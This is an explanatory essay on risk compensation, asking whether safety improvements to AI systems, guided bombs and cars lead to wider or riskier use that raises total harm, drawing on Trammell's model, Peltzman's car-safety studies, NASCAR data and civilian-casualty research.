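# Does making AI systems safer per use lead to riskier and wider deployment?

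## How total harm can rise while each use becomes safer

A safety improvement usually lowers the harm a technology does per use. It can also change how often people use the technology, where they use it and how much they stake on it, and those changes can add more harm than the improvement removes. Economists call this behaviour risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules. It may now be relevant to AI because developers add safety measures to their systems and then open them to more people and more kinds of work.

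Guided bombs are an older example. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a tail kit that uses satellite and inertial navigation to steer an ordinary free-fall bomb to its aim point. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, put the price of a kit at roughly $20,000 and its typical error at about 20 feet from as far as 15 miles away. Aimed at the same building, a guided bomb is less likely than an unguided one to hit the house next door. But Schmitt pointed out that precision lets attackers strike targets, especially in cities, that were once off-limits because too many civilians would probably have died.

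In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of the large increase in its capabilities. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. In June, after building stronger safeguards, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems now detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, which lowers the risk without removing Fable 5's capabilities. A dangerous request to Fable 5 is less likely to do harm than it would be without these safeguards, but far more people can now make one.

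### Counting the harm

Harm per use is the expected harm from one strike, trip, request or task in a given setting. A setting is the kind of place or task in which people use the technology: open country or a city, a motorway or a hospital, a vetted group of customers or the general public. Total harm multiplies harm per use by the number of uses and adds the results up over all settings:

H = Σ nₛ × hₛ

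Here nₛ is the number of uses in setting s, and hₛ is the harm per use there.

Road-safety researchers have long split harm per use into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage when it does. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, wrote expected deaths as exposure (the amount of traffic) times risk (injuries per unit of traffic) times consequence (deaths per injury). Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat the misuse of AI models similarly. They multiply the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from a success, then add up the results for the different routes an attacker might take.

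For a single setting the formula gives a simple break-even rule. Suppose people use a technology n times at a harm of h each, and an improvement cuts h by a fraction r. If use grows to n′, total harm goes from nh to n′(1 − r)h. The second figure is larger than the first only if

n′/n > 1/(1 − r)

An 11% rise in use cancels a 10% cut in harm per use. If harm per use is halved, use has to double before total harm returns to its earlier level. After a 90% cut it has to grow tenfold, and after a 99% cut a hundredfold. More use can therefore easily cancel a small safety gain, but it is hard for use within one setting to grow enough to cancel a very large one.

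Yearly US road deaths rose over one long period in which driving became safer per mile, and fell over the next. Between 1921 and 1972, the death rate fell 82%, from about 24 to 4.3 per 100 million vehicle miles, so total deaths would rise only if driving grew by more than the break-even factor of about 5.6. Driving grew by a factor of 23, and yearly deaths rose from about 13,000 to about 55,000. From 1972 to 2024, the rate fell by a further 73%, for a break-even factor of about 3.6. Driving grew by a factor of only 2.6, and yearly deaths fell to about 39,000.

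Driving increased because incomes rose, cars became cheaper and governments built roads, not because cars became safer. The break-even rule shows whether growth in use outweighed a safety gain, but it doesn't show whether the safety gain caused the growth. A safety gain can lead people to use a technology more only if safety concerns had been holding them back, as they did when Anthropic limited its release in April and as they do when a commander refuses to bomb a city.

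### An invented example with two settings

The single-setting rule can badly understate the problem once an improvement opens a setting that had been closed. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes in open country, each killing 0.1 civilians on average. A strike in a city would kill 2 on average. The air force accepts at most one expected civilian death per strike, so it bars strikes in cities. Then a better guidance system halves the expected deaths per strike everywhere. A city strike now meets the limit, with one expected death, and the air force approves 200 of them.

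| | Strikes before | Deaths per strike before | Deaths before | Strikes after | Deaths per strike after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |
| City | 0 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| All settings | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.21 | 250 |

Deaths rise from 100 to 250, although the number of strikes rises by only 20%. In a single setting, the number of strikes would have to double to cancel a halving of the risk per strike. Here, 50 city strikes would have been enough to cancel it. Total deaths rise even though the air force stays within its limit on the harm from each strike, because that limit does not cap the total.

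The average per strike has doubled, although both settings became safer, because a larger share of strikes now takes place in the more dangerous one. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the new guidance system was worse than the old one, while someone who saw only the open-country figures would conclude that it had saved 50 lives. An average can also fall when nothing has become safer, if many more uses take place in a very safe setting. This matters for AI models because most of their use is harmless. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, so an average over all sessions is a poor guide to the few dangerous ones.

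An AI company's choice of how to release a model is much like the choice between country and city. Anterola and colleagues give each form of release a multiplier for expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's own servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and possibly higher for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. A model that is unacceptable for public access might therefore be acceptable for a vetted group. In their worked example, a model that can sometimes complete a whole simulated network attack would have to be held to about 1.5% of the public-access level to keep the added harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. Moving from that level to public access multiplies expected harm by about 67, so by the break-even rule safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm per use to hold the total steady. Many of the inputs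 are illustrative values they chose, so the 1.5% is a rough order of magnitude at best.

### More uses, more dangerous settings, larger consequences

The air force in the example changed where it struck, but it could have raised the death toll in two other ways without going near a city. It could have flown more of the same missions, since 2,500 strikes in open country at 0.05 deaths each would kill 125 people. It could also have chosen targets where each failure would kill more people. Suppose the original 0.1 deaths per strike came from one strike in 50 going wrong and killing five people. Better guidance reduces failures to one in 100, so the air force now trusts the weapon near a dam or a chemical works, where a failure kills 15. The 1,000 strikes then kill 150 people.

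Conetta (2017), a defence analyst, considered similar questions about American air power. Conetta concluded that better targeting lowers the threshold for going to war and so makes wars more frequent, that air forces "spend down" their improved safety by attacking less safe targets, and that better targeting makes it easier to bring down a whole government and its infrastructure, with fatal chaos afterwards. The evidence cited was US air campaigns in a dozen countries since the Cold War, deadly strikes on wrong targets in residential areas, and the collapse of the governments in Iraq and Afghanistan.

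The fact that these events happened does not mean that accuracy caused them. Governments go to war for many reasons, and the hundreds of thousands of war deaths that Conetta counts include a great many that bombs did not cause. His last question also concerns something slightly different from a failure, because strikes can bring down a state even when they hit exactly what the crew aimed at.

The three responses call for different evidence. Counts of missions, miles or requests will show whether use has grown. A move into more dangerous settings can be detected only if someone records where each use took place and how risky that place already was. Larger consequences are the hardest to detect, because a technology that rarely fails may run for years before a serious failure, and its record will look excellent until then. The responses also need different remedies, since operators could stay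 under a limit on the number of uses while switching from farmland to cities, and a ban on use in cities would still allow use at a dam in the countryside.

In practice the categories overlap. A city is more dangerous partly because one failure there kills more people, so the danger is also a matter of consequences. The multipliers that Anterola and colleagues use combine more than one response, since opening a model to the public both increases the number of requests and changes who makes them. Often there are no data on the first step. Nilsson noted that analysts tend to drop the exposure figures once they have calculated a risk rate, and that researchers rarely study how a safety measure affects the amount of traffic.

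The definition of one use also matters. Conetta estimates that destroying a target today might take 2% as many weapons as in the Vietnam era. An air force could thus hit many more targets while dropping fewer bombs, so use would fall if measured in bombs but rise if measured in targets. Either unit is valid, but harm per use and the number of uses have to be measured in the same unit.

### Compared with what?

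Total harm can rise after a safety improvement and still be lower than it would have been without the improvement. Nobody observes that counterfactual, so the rise alone does not show that the improvement made things worse.

In the invented example, the guidance system could have raised or lowered total deaths with the same strike records, depending on what would have happened without it. If the air force would have left the city alone, the system led to 150 extra deaths. If an army would instead have taken the city with artillery and killed 400 civilians, 500 people would have died without the system, counting the 100 in open country. With it, 250 died, so it prevented 250 deaths.

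Schmitt argued that guided weapons make new targets available, creating what he called a net increase in *potential* harm to civilians. But he also noted that accurate bombs can carry smaller charges and that crews less often have to strike a target twice. Commanders who aim at particular effects instead of general destruction need to hit fewer targets, and the war may end sooner. Schmitt described these effects in principle and did not add them up, so his analysis explains why it is uncertain whether total harm rises but does not resolve the question.

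The extra uses of AI models may replace older tools that could do the same damage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing tools already allow, and notes that most evaluations still don't measure this systematically. It also warns that a comparison on release day is not enough, because users may later modify the model and weaken its protections. The size of the added harm depends heavily on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that would occur without any AI. A developer that compares its model only with rival models already on the market will usually find a smaller addition, and a long series of releases could add a lot of harm in total even if each adds little by that standard.

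Anthropic also sold Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so some of the growth in use would be due to the lower price rather than improved safety.

Single accidents are no substitute for this kind of comparison, though they often determine what happens. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) discusses the withdrawal of the robotaxi company Cruise's cars from the streets after an event that would not have occurred with a human making the decision. The event did not contradict the statistics on the relative safety of robotaxis, but those statistics seem to have had little influence on the decision to withdraw the cars. People can identify the victim of a machine's mistake, but not the person a human driver would have hit.

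Finally, wider use can bring enough benefit to justify more total harm. Americans in 1972 benefited greatly from driving 23 times as far as in 1921, and few of them would have given up the travel to return to the 1921 death toll. Anthropic likewise justifies wider access by what its models can do for software security and drug research. The law of war makes a similar comparison explicit by forbidding attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Schmitt stresses that "excessive" does not mean "extensive", so an attack that kills many people can still be lawful if the military advantage is large enough.

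The strength of this defence depends on who bears the risk. A driver who goes faster because of better brakes saves time and bears part of the danger, so the choice is some evidence that the trade is a good one, at least for the driver, though pedestrians gain nothing from it. Civilians near a target have no say in whether a more accurate bomb makes it acceptable to strike, and people harmed by the misuse of an AI model may never have used one. In such cases, the growth in use shows that the users gained, but not that the gain was worth the harm.

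## When lower risk brings enough extra use to cancel the gain

The invented air force lost its safety gain because it followed a crude rule, a fixed limit on deaths per strike. In a simple model that the economist Philip Trammell published in 2024, even a developer who understands the risk perfectly and weighs it properly can respond to better safety work by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely.

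### Trammell's model

Safety work, S, is the effort that people have already put into making a technology safe. The developer sees S and then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is, how widely it is deployed, or both. The system then either causes a catastrophe or proves safe. The probability that it proves safe is

P = exp(−C/S)

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer. If no catastrophe happens, the developer gets C + k, where k is the value of life without the technology. If k is positive, the developer would rather go without the technology than suffer a catastrophe.

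Trammell measures C by its value to the developer, so one unit of C is whatever increase in capability or reach adds one unit to the payoff. C = 0 is the highest level of capability that carries no risk of catastrophe, and some AI may exist at that level.

The ratio C/S corresponds to total harm in the earlier formula, with C as the amount of use and 1/S as the harm per unit of use.

The developer chooses C to make the expected payoff, exp(−C/S) × (C + k), as large as possible. A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit, and it lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. It is worth going on until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. The best choice is therefore

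C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this back into the formula for P gives the chance of survival when S is at least k:

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, k/S and the chance of survival both shrink as S grows. The table shows the results for k = 1. Its last two columns cap C at 3.

| Safety work S | C with no ceiling | Chance of survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Chance of survival |
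|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

When safety (S) is 1, the technology is so dangerous that the developer doesn't use it, and everyone survives. When S rises from 2 to 4, the harm per unit of use halves but use (C) triples, so the extra use more than cancels the safety gain. If nothing limits use, the chance of survival keeps falling towards 0.37 as safety improves.

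The developer is acting rationally, since its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to about 1.9 at S = 4. It values the extra capability more than the lost safety. Someone who puts a higher value on life without the technology may be worse off. With a k of 5, the value of the developer's choices to that person would fall from 5 at S = 1 to about 3.8 at S = 4. Trammell thought such differences were plausible in AI, since people who care mainly about the next few decades may accept a gamble that people who care about the distant future would refuse.

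The result depends on k. If k is 0, meaning the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe, the chance of survival is 0.37 at every level of S, and extra use exactly cancels the gain from safety work. If k is negative, safety work raises the chance of survival, because the developer was already willing to run very large risks to avoid going without AI.

The result also depends on whether the developer chooses C before or after the safety work. If the developer has already settled on C = 1 and cannot change it, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.78. In reality developers respond to safety work after a delay, and until they do, the work raises the chance of survival. Trammell leaves out the possibility that outside safety work may lead the developer to do less of its own. He also leaves out competition between developers, which may make the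 offset larger.

### What happens when use reaches a ceiling

This model depends heavily on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. Real developers face costs and limited demand, so there is some level of use they would not exceed even if safety were no concern. In the table's last two columns that level is 3. The developer reaches it at S = 4, and further safety work can't be offset, because use no longer increases. At S = 10 the chance of survival is back up to 0.74.

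So as safety work increases, the chance of survival first falls and then rises. Trammell expects this pattern to be typical when k is positive and use has a ceiling. Recovery can take a lot of safety work, though. In this example, the chance of survival doesn't get back to 0.9 until S reaches about 28, and it never quite returns to 1.

Trammell's real-world example is aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do now. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly lowered the chance of a crash per flight. Airlines had little reason to respond by flying more recklessly, which would offer passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved. It is hard to dispute that making planes safe enough for wide use increased the number of crashes. But the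 claim about later safety work concerns harm per flight, and total harm also depends on how many more flights people take.

Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is much more dangerous, and it kills fewer people in total. Trammell thinks that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now, and so cause more deaths. This is a guess, and the law also keeps people away from heroin (though largely because the drug is dangerous). But the comparison illustrates well what it means for use to be far below its ceiling.

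More generally, according to Trammell, we should typically expect extra use to more than cancel the safety gain if life without the technology is better than the catastrophe and fear of the catastrophe is keeping use far below its ceiling. The first condition holds for most dangerous technologies. The second, which requires a great deal of restraint, fails more often. In 2024, Trammell thought it mostly failed for AI because safety concerns were not yet holding developers back much.

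That is one reason Trammell thinks the offset is usually only partial, despite the model's more alarming results. Another is the delay before users respond. He also notes that researchers who measure the effects of safety improvements usually find at least some benefit.

Trammell points out that the sharp corner at the ceiling is unrealistic. In the table, the developer matches every extra unit of S with a unit of C until it reaches 3, and then doesn't respond at all to further increases in S. In practice, making planes 1% safer wouldn't make pilots 1% more careless, but it would probably make them a little more careless. So some offset is likely even near the ceiling.

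### Safety work as a fall in the price of capability

A developer who values survival may still accept a lower chance of it when safety improves. Trammell's explanation is that safety work, despite its name, mostly reduces the risk that comes with *capability*, which gives the developer more reason to choose capability over survival. When S doubles, the developer can have twice as much C at the same chance of survival, so each unit of C carries half as much risk.

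Trammell compares a developer choosing between capability and survival to a shopper choosing between carrots and potatoes. If carrots become cheaper, the shopper will probably buy more of them, but may buy more or fewer potatoes. A shopper who likes a fixed mixture in a stew will spend some of the savings on potatoes, while one who thinks the two are much the same will switch to carrots. When k is positive, survival is worth something even without capability, so a developer can do without capability while it is very risky and switch to it when the risk falls.

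Safety work doesn't have to have this effect at every level of capability. It could make a moderately capable system the developer was going to deploy anyway much safer, while doing little for the more powerful system it was holding back. The developer would then give up less capability for the same gain in the chance of survival, so it would have less reason to move to the powerful system. Trammell recommends looking for work of this kind, other things being equal, but notes that there are also good reasons to make the most capable systems safer.

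The comparison with prices also explains why a full offset is not inevitable. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib in 2023, described risk compensation as an application of the law of demand. When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, but their total spending rises only if demand is sensitive enough to the price.

### When the developer misjudges the risk

In Trammell's model, safety work backfires even though the developer judges the risk correctly. Popular explanations of risk compensation often suggest that people take more risk because they feel safer than they are. That mistake isn't necessary for the effect, but it does change its size.

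Suppose k = 1 and safety work raises S from 2 to 4. The chance of survival was 0.61 before the improvement. Afterward, it depends on how large the developer thinks the improvement was.

| What the developer believes S is now | C it chooses | Actual chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (it does not notice the improvement) | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.29 |

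The same safety work can thus help, do nothing or do serious damage, depending mostly on whether the developer exaggerates the *improvement*. A developer that always thinks S is twice its true value takes more risk at every level, and its chance of survival at S = 2 is only 0.22. Doubling S then lowers that chance to 0.17, the same kind of backfire as before.

So, other things being equal, safety work helps most when users underrate it. Trammell mentions secret safety work as the extreme case, but a developer usually has to know about a safety technique to use it. Correcting a false sense of security is more practical. If tests show that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer has a reason to lower C, while S stays the same.

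### Car safety rules

Researchers have mostly measured risk compensation in driving. Drivers generally prefer a slower journey to a fatal crash, so k is positive, and the main question is how much the danger restrains them.

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Peltzman estimated the rules' effect by comparing trends in published death figures with economic and other variables. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman more cautiously described the evidence as broadly consistent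 with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

Others soon disputed the finding. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies that found seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. O'Roark, in *Safety at the racetrack*, summarises the rest of the argument. Robertson thought Peltzman had built the model incorrectly and left out a relevant variable, and found no sign of riskier driving after correcting it. Graham and Garber showed in 1984 that the result was fragile, and their own version suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives, with no increase in pedestrian deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Chirinko and Harper (1993)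 found some support for Peltzman but conceded that the cause of the offsetting behaviour was hard to determine.

This is difficult to settle with national statistics because the answer depends on how many people would have died without the rules, and a modest change in the statistical model can move that estimate by more than the effect under study. The critics are more convincing about the size of the offset, since the finding of a full offset did not hold when the model or the data changed, but their work doesn't show that the offset was zero. Trammell points out that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, so studies of the first few years could miss part of the response.

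### Anti-lock brakes in Munich

An experiment avoids much of this difficulty. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, which help drivers keep control on slippery roads by stopping the wheels from locking under hard braking. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested a strong version of risk compensation called risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour until they are back at the level of risk they accept. If the theory were right, better brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run.

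They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports that the two groups had the same overall crash rate but different types of crashes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced total harm. The offset therefore looks partial when measured by harm, although it looks full when measured by the number of crashes.

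Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions. Overestimating safety is the kind of misjudgement that makes the offset larger in Trammell's model.

The evidence from ordinary drivers is more mixed. Evans, who worked at General Motors, compared the 1991 versions of seven GM models, which had no anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them as standard. In police data from five US states, the risk of crashing on wet roads relative to dry ones was 10% lower for cars with the brakes, and the risk of rolling over relative to other crashes was 39% higher. On wet roads, cars with the brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car in front and about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The margins of error on the rollover and hit-from-behind figures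 are wide.

Some of this may have causes other than compensation. A car that stops sooner may be hit by a car behind that can't, even if its driver hasn't changed how they drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, compared the speeds of passing cars and found no significant difference between those with anti-lock brakes and those without. It also found that cars with the brakes ran off the road more often, and suggested that some drivers might be using the brakes incorrectly. But Henderson cites later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, so they may have used up part of the safety gain by driving closer rather than faster.

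Evans also describes Canadian insurance data in which cars with the brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe, so the two effects almost exactly cancelled. Counting only crashes would have shown a clear improvement in Canada but none in Munich.

### Safer cars in NASCAR

NASCAR, the main US stock car racing series, offers cleaner data than ordinary roads because the cars are similar, the drivers are all professionals, safety equipment is compulsory and races stop for rain. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used NASCAR data to study how drivers respond to safer cars. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that the study covered 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Five long-serving drivers, including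 Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars became safer.

Total injuries still fell. If a 10% improvement means a 10% lower chance of injury in a crash, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more crashes, then injuries fall by about 8% instead of 10%. The extra recklessness cancels about a fifth of the gain.

In 2001, after Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona, NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint, which keeps the head from whipping forward on impact. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) compared data from individual races and found that the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased. Spectators and pit crews, the mechanics who service cars during a race, faced more risk than before.

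Some of the benefit to drivers may have come from other changes. According to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*, tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that nobody had died in competition in about 3,000 crashes over the five years after Earnhardt's death. That record reflects softer walls and better seats as well as the restraint.

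The risk to bystanders deserves more attention than it gets in these studies' headline results. A head restraint makes a crash much less dangerous for the driver but doesn't protect a mechanic standing in the pit lane. Crashes would have to multiply many times over to cancel the driver's benefit, while *any* increase in crashes leaves the mechanic worse off. Peltzman reported the same pattern for pedestrians. Better brakes can have the opposite effect, because they help a driver avoid hitting other people. Evans cites a study of fatal crashes in which anti-lock brakes were associated with more risk for people in the car and less for other road users.

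### Does distance from the ceiling explain the differences?

Trammell suggests that people offset more of a safety improvement when they have more to gain from taking risks. A racing driver who goes slightly faster has a noticeably better chance of winning, so racing drivers may be driving much more slowly and less aggressively than they would if racing were less dangerous. An ordinary driver saves a few minutes at most by speeding, and an airline passenger gains almost nothing from a reckless pilot. The offset should therefore be largest in racing, smaller on the road and smallest in the air. Taxi drivers might fall between racers and other motorists, because a faster trip leaves time for another fare.

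The measurements fit this order only loosely. If Peltzman was right, ordinary drivers offset the whole gain and NASCAR drivers offset only about a fifth of it, which is the reverse of what Trammell's explanation predicts. The explanation fits the measurements better if Peltzman's critics were right.

Results also differ within racing. Potter, in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. That is a full offset, although going faster is about as valuable in Formula One as in NASCAR. Perhaps Formula One was so deadly then that its drivers were holding back much more. This would fit the model, but it is speculation as far as these studies go, since none measured how people would drive if crashes were harmless. Without that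 measurement, one can explain almost any result afterwards by saying that the drivers were near their ceiling or far from it.

A safety measure's visibility may matter just as much. A racing driver knows about a new head restraint because he has to put it on, and a taxi driver can feel anti-lock brakes working, but few motorists think about the padding in their instrument panel. By Trammell's own reasoning, people compensate for the improvement they perceive, so hidden measures should produce a smaller offset even when drivers are far from the ceiling.

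A more basic limit is that these studies mostly measure how people drive, not how much or where they drive. NASCAR sets its own calendar, and Munich's taxis would have been on the road with either kind of brakes. In the model, the largest change comes when a technology goes from too dangerous to use to just safe enough, as flying once did, and none of these studies covers such a change. They are therefore better evidence about how much risk people take in an existing setting than about whether they start using a technology in new ones.

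NASCAR has also tried a cap on speed, which resembles Trammell's suggestion of pairing safety work with a cap on C. In 1987 Bobby Allison's car left the ground at 210 miles per hour and nearly flew into the grandstand at Talladega. NASCAR then required restrictor plates, which limit the air reaching the engine, at its two fastest tracks. O'Roark reports that qualifying speeds, which had peaked at nearly 213 miles per hour, averaged just under 187 in 2000 and 2001, and writes that nobody disputes that spectators became safer. But a limit on speed still leaves drivers other ways to take risks, and many drivers thought the plates had made racing more dangerous for them. They blamed the plates for pile-ups such as the one at Talladega in October 2001, which took out 16 of 43 cars.

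## What guidance changed about a single strike

Guided weapons are a fuller test of risk compensation than racing cars, because an air force can take them into settings it used to avoid. The more harm guidance removed from each strike, the more extra use it would take to cancel the benefit. The amount of harm removed varies a great deal with the size of the bomb and what the attackers know about the target.

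Most guided bombs steer by laser, satellite or both. With laser guidance, someone in an aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the bomb detects the reflected light with a sensor in its nose and steers towards it. The bomb can follow a moving car, but cloud, smoke or dust may block the beam. A satellite-guided bomb such as the JDAM works out its position as it falls and steers to a set of coordinates. It can be used through cloud and sandstorms, but it goes to the coordinates even if the target is no longer there.

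### Accuracy and blast

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. The other half land outside it, some of them well outside. If the misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, the share that land more than a distance r away is

(1/2)^((r/CEP)²)

So one weapon in 16 lands more than twice the CEP from its aim point.

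Conetta (2004), in *Disappearing the Dead*, put the CEP of the guided weapons used in Iraq in 2003 at 3 to 15 metres, averaging about 8. That is enough for some bombs aimed at the centre of a building to land in the street or on the building next door. But the blast reaches much further than the typical error. A 500-pound bomb kills or severely damages almost everything within 20 metres, and a 2,000-pound bomb within 35 metres. Conetta argued that guided bombs work so well partly because a near miss still destroys the target. Large warheads also make up for the lower accuracy of satellite guidance, which is cheaper than laser guidance.

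An invented example shows who benefits from better accuracy. For about a 90% chance of destroying a target, an air force needs ten unguided 2,000-pound bombs with a CEP of 60 metres, but only one guided bomb with a CEP of 8 metres. The table gives the chance that at least one bomb lands close enough to each place to cause severe damage there.

| | Ten unguided 2,000-lb bombs | One guided 2,000-lb bomb | One guided 500-lb bomb |
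|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 91% | Over 99% | 99% |
| House 30 metres away | 86% | 74% | 5% |
| House 100 metres away | 32% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Guidance almost removes the risk of severe damage to the house 100 metres away, but barely reduces it for the house at 30 metres, because a 2,000-pound bomb that lands exactly on target destroys that house too. The people in the nearer house become much safer only if the air force uses the better accuracy to switch to a smaller bomb. People in the open aren't safe even at 100 metres. Conetta cites an 83% chance that a 2,000-pound bomb incapacitates an unprotected soldier within that distance.

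Air forces have not always made the switch. In Iraq in 2003, the US-led coalition dropped more than 5,000 bombs weighing 2,000 pounds each. Of these, 99% were guided, compared with only 56% of its 500-pound bombs.

### More guided weapons, fewer bombs per target

Fox, a critic of strategies built on precision strikes, gives the guided share of the munitions used in four wars:

| War | Guided share |
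|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 29% |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% |

These percentages describe how the weapons reached their targets, but some guided weapons are not at all precise in their effects. About three-quarters of the cluster bombs used in Iraq in 2003 were guided, but each spread hundreds of bomblets over about 20 acres. Between 5% and 10% of the bomblets failed to explode and became accidental landmines.

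Guidance greatly reduced the effort needed to destroy a target. An air force today needs only about 2% as many weapons per target as in the Vietnam era and, by Conetta's estimate, might need only an eighth as many aircraft. If a target once took 50 bombs from eight aircraft, one aircraft can now destroy it with one bomb, and an aircraft carrying several bombs can attack several targets in a flight. Meilinger (2015), in *Sanctuary from Above*, went further, writing that one guided weapon does the work of hundreds of unguided ones. Either the reduced effort or the greater safety for people nearby could lead an air force to strike more targets.

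Fox doubts that the saving is real, because accurate strikes often fail to achieve their purpose and lead to more strikes. In March and April 2003, the United States tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders with precision strikes. The strikes killed none of the leaders and more than 100 bystanders. Fox concludes that strategies built on precision increase civilian casualties, but he concedes that nobody can rerun a battle with unguided bombs to check. His examples show that accuracy doesn't guarantee success, but not that unguided bombs would have killed fewer people.

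### The case that guidance saves civilians

Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot with a doctorate in military history, makes the case with figures from Afghanistan. Coalition aircraft carried out 5,342 strikes with major munitions there in 2006 and 2007, and Human Rights Watch found that 35 air strikes, or about 0.7%, had caused civilian casualties. Only two of the 35 were planned in advance. Ground troops under attack had called for the other 33, which left little time for the usual checks. Meilinger does not say how many of the 5,342 strikes were planned, so readers can't calculate how much safer the planned ones were. But the figures suggest that time to check a target matters a great deal, even with accurate weapons.

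US Air Force analysts reached a similar figure. According to Sewall's *Chasing Success* (2016), they compared military strike reports from January 2006 to July 2008 with incidents documented by Human Rights Watch, and matched 25 incidents to 64 air strikes. They concluded that at worst about 0.9% of strikes had harmed civilians. Sewall, who had directed a military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, thought it unlikely that the analysts had found every case, but noted that the share would still be very small if the true number were two or three times as high.

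Military lawyers and officers also stress what guidance makes possible. In Just Security, writers with experience of military operations called the development of air-delivered munitions perhaps the most significant advance in reducing civilian casualties. Planners can delay the fuse so that the bomb explodes inside a building and the walls absorb part of the blast. They can choose a direction of attack that throws fragments away from nearby homes, or aim at the far side of a building. These techniques would not help much if the bomb were likely to land 60 metres away.

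If such precautions still leave civilians at risk, planners make a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will probably kill or injure. They use data on population density, the strength of buildings and the time of day, and replace standard assumptions with current intelligence where they have it. The estimate can be badly wrong if they are mistaken about what the building is or who is inside.

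### Accurate strikes on the wrong people

In September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed the two neighbouring houses they were aiming at in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. The coalition posted a video of the strike online and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. Basim Razzo, who survived, later watched the video. "One rocket here, and one rocket there. It was not a mistake," he says in *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017).

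*"Mistakes" in War* (2024), which the journalist Azmat Khan co-wrote, describes the military's reasons for the attack. Analysts had seen up to seven men outside one of the houses, some opening and closing a gate for arriving cars, and took this as a sign that the Islamic State (ISIS) controlled the building. They saw no weapons, but reasoned that ISIS fighters often hid them.

Khan and Gopal found no sign of a nearby ISIS target in about half of the sampled strikes that killed civilians. If those strikes killed as many civilians on average as the others, even a perfectly accurate weapon with almost no blast could have prevented only about half the deaths. Under the break-even rule, doubling the number of strikes would then cancel that gain.

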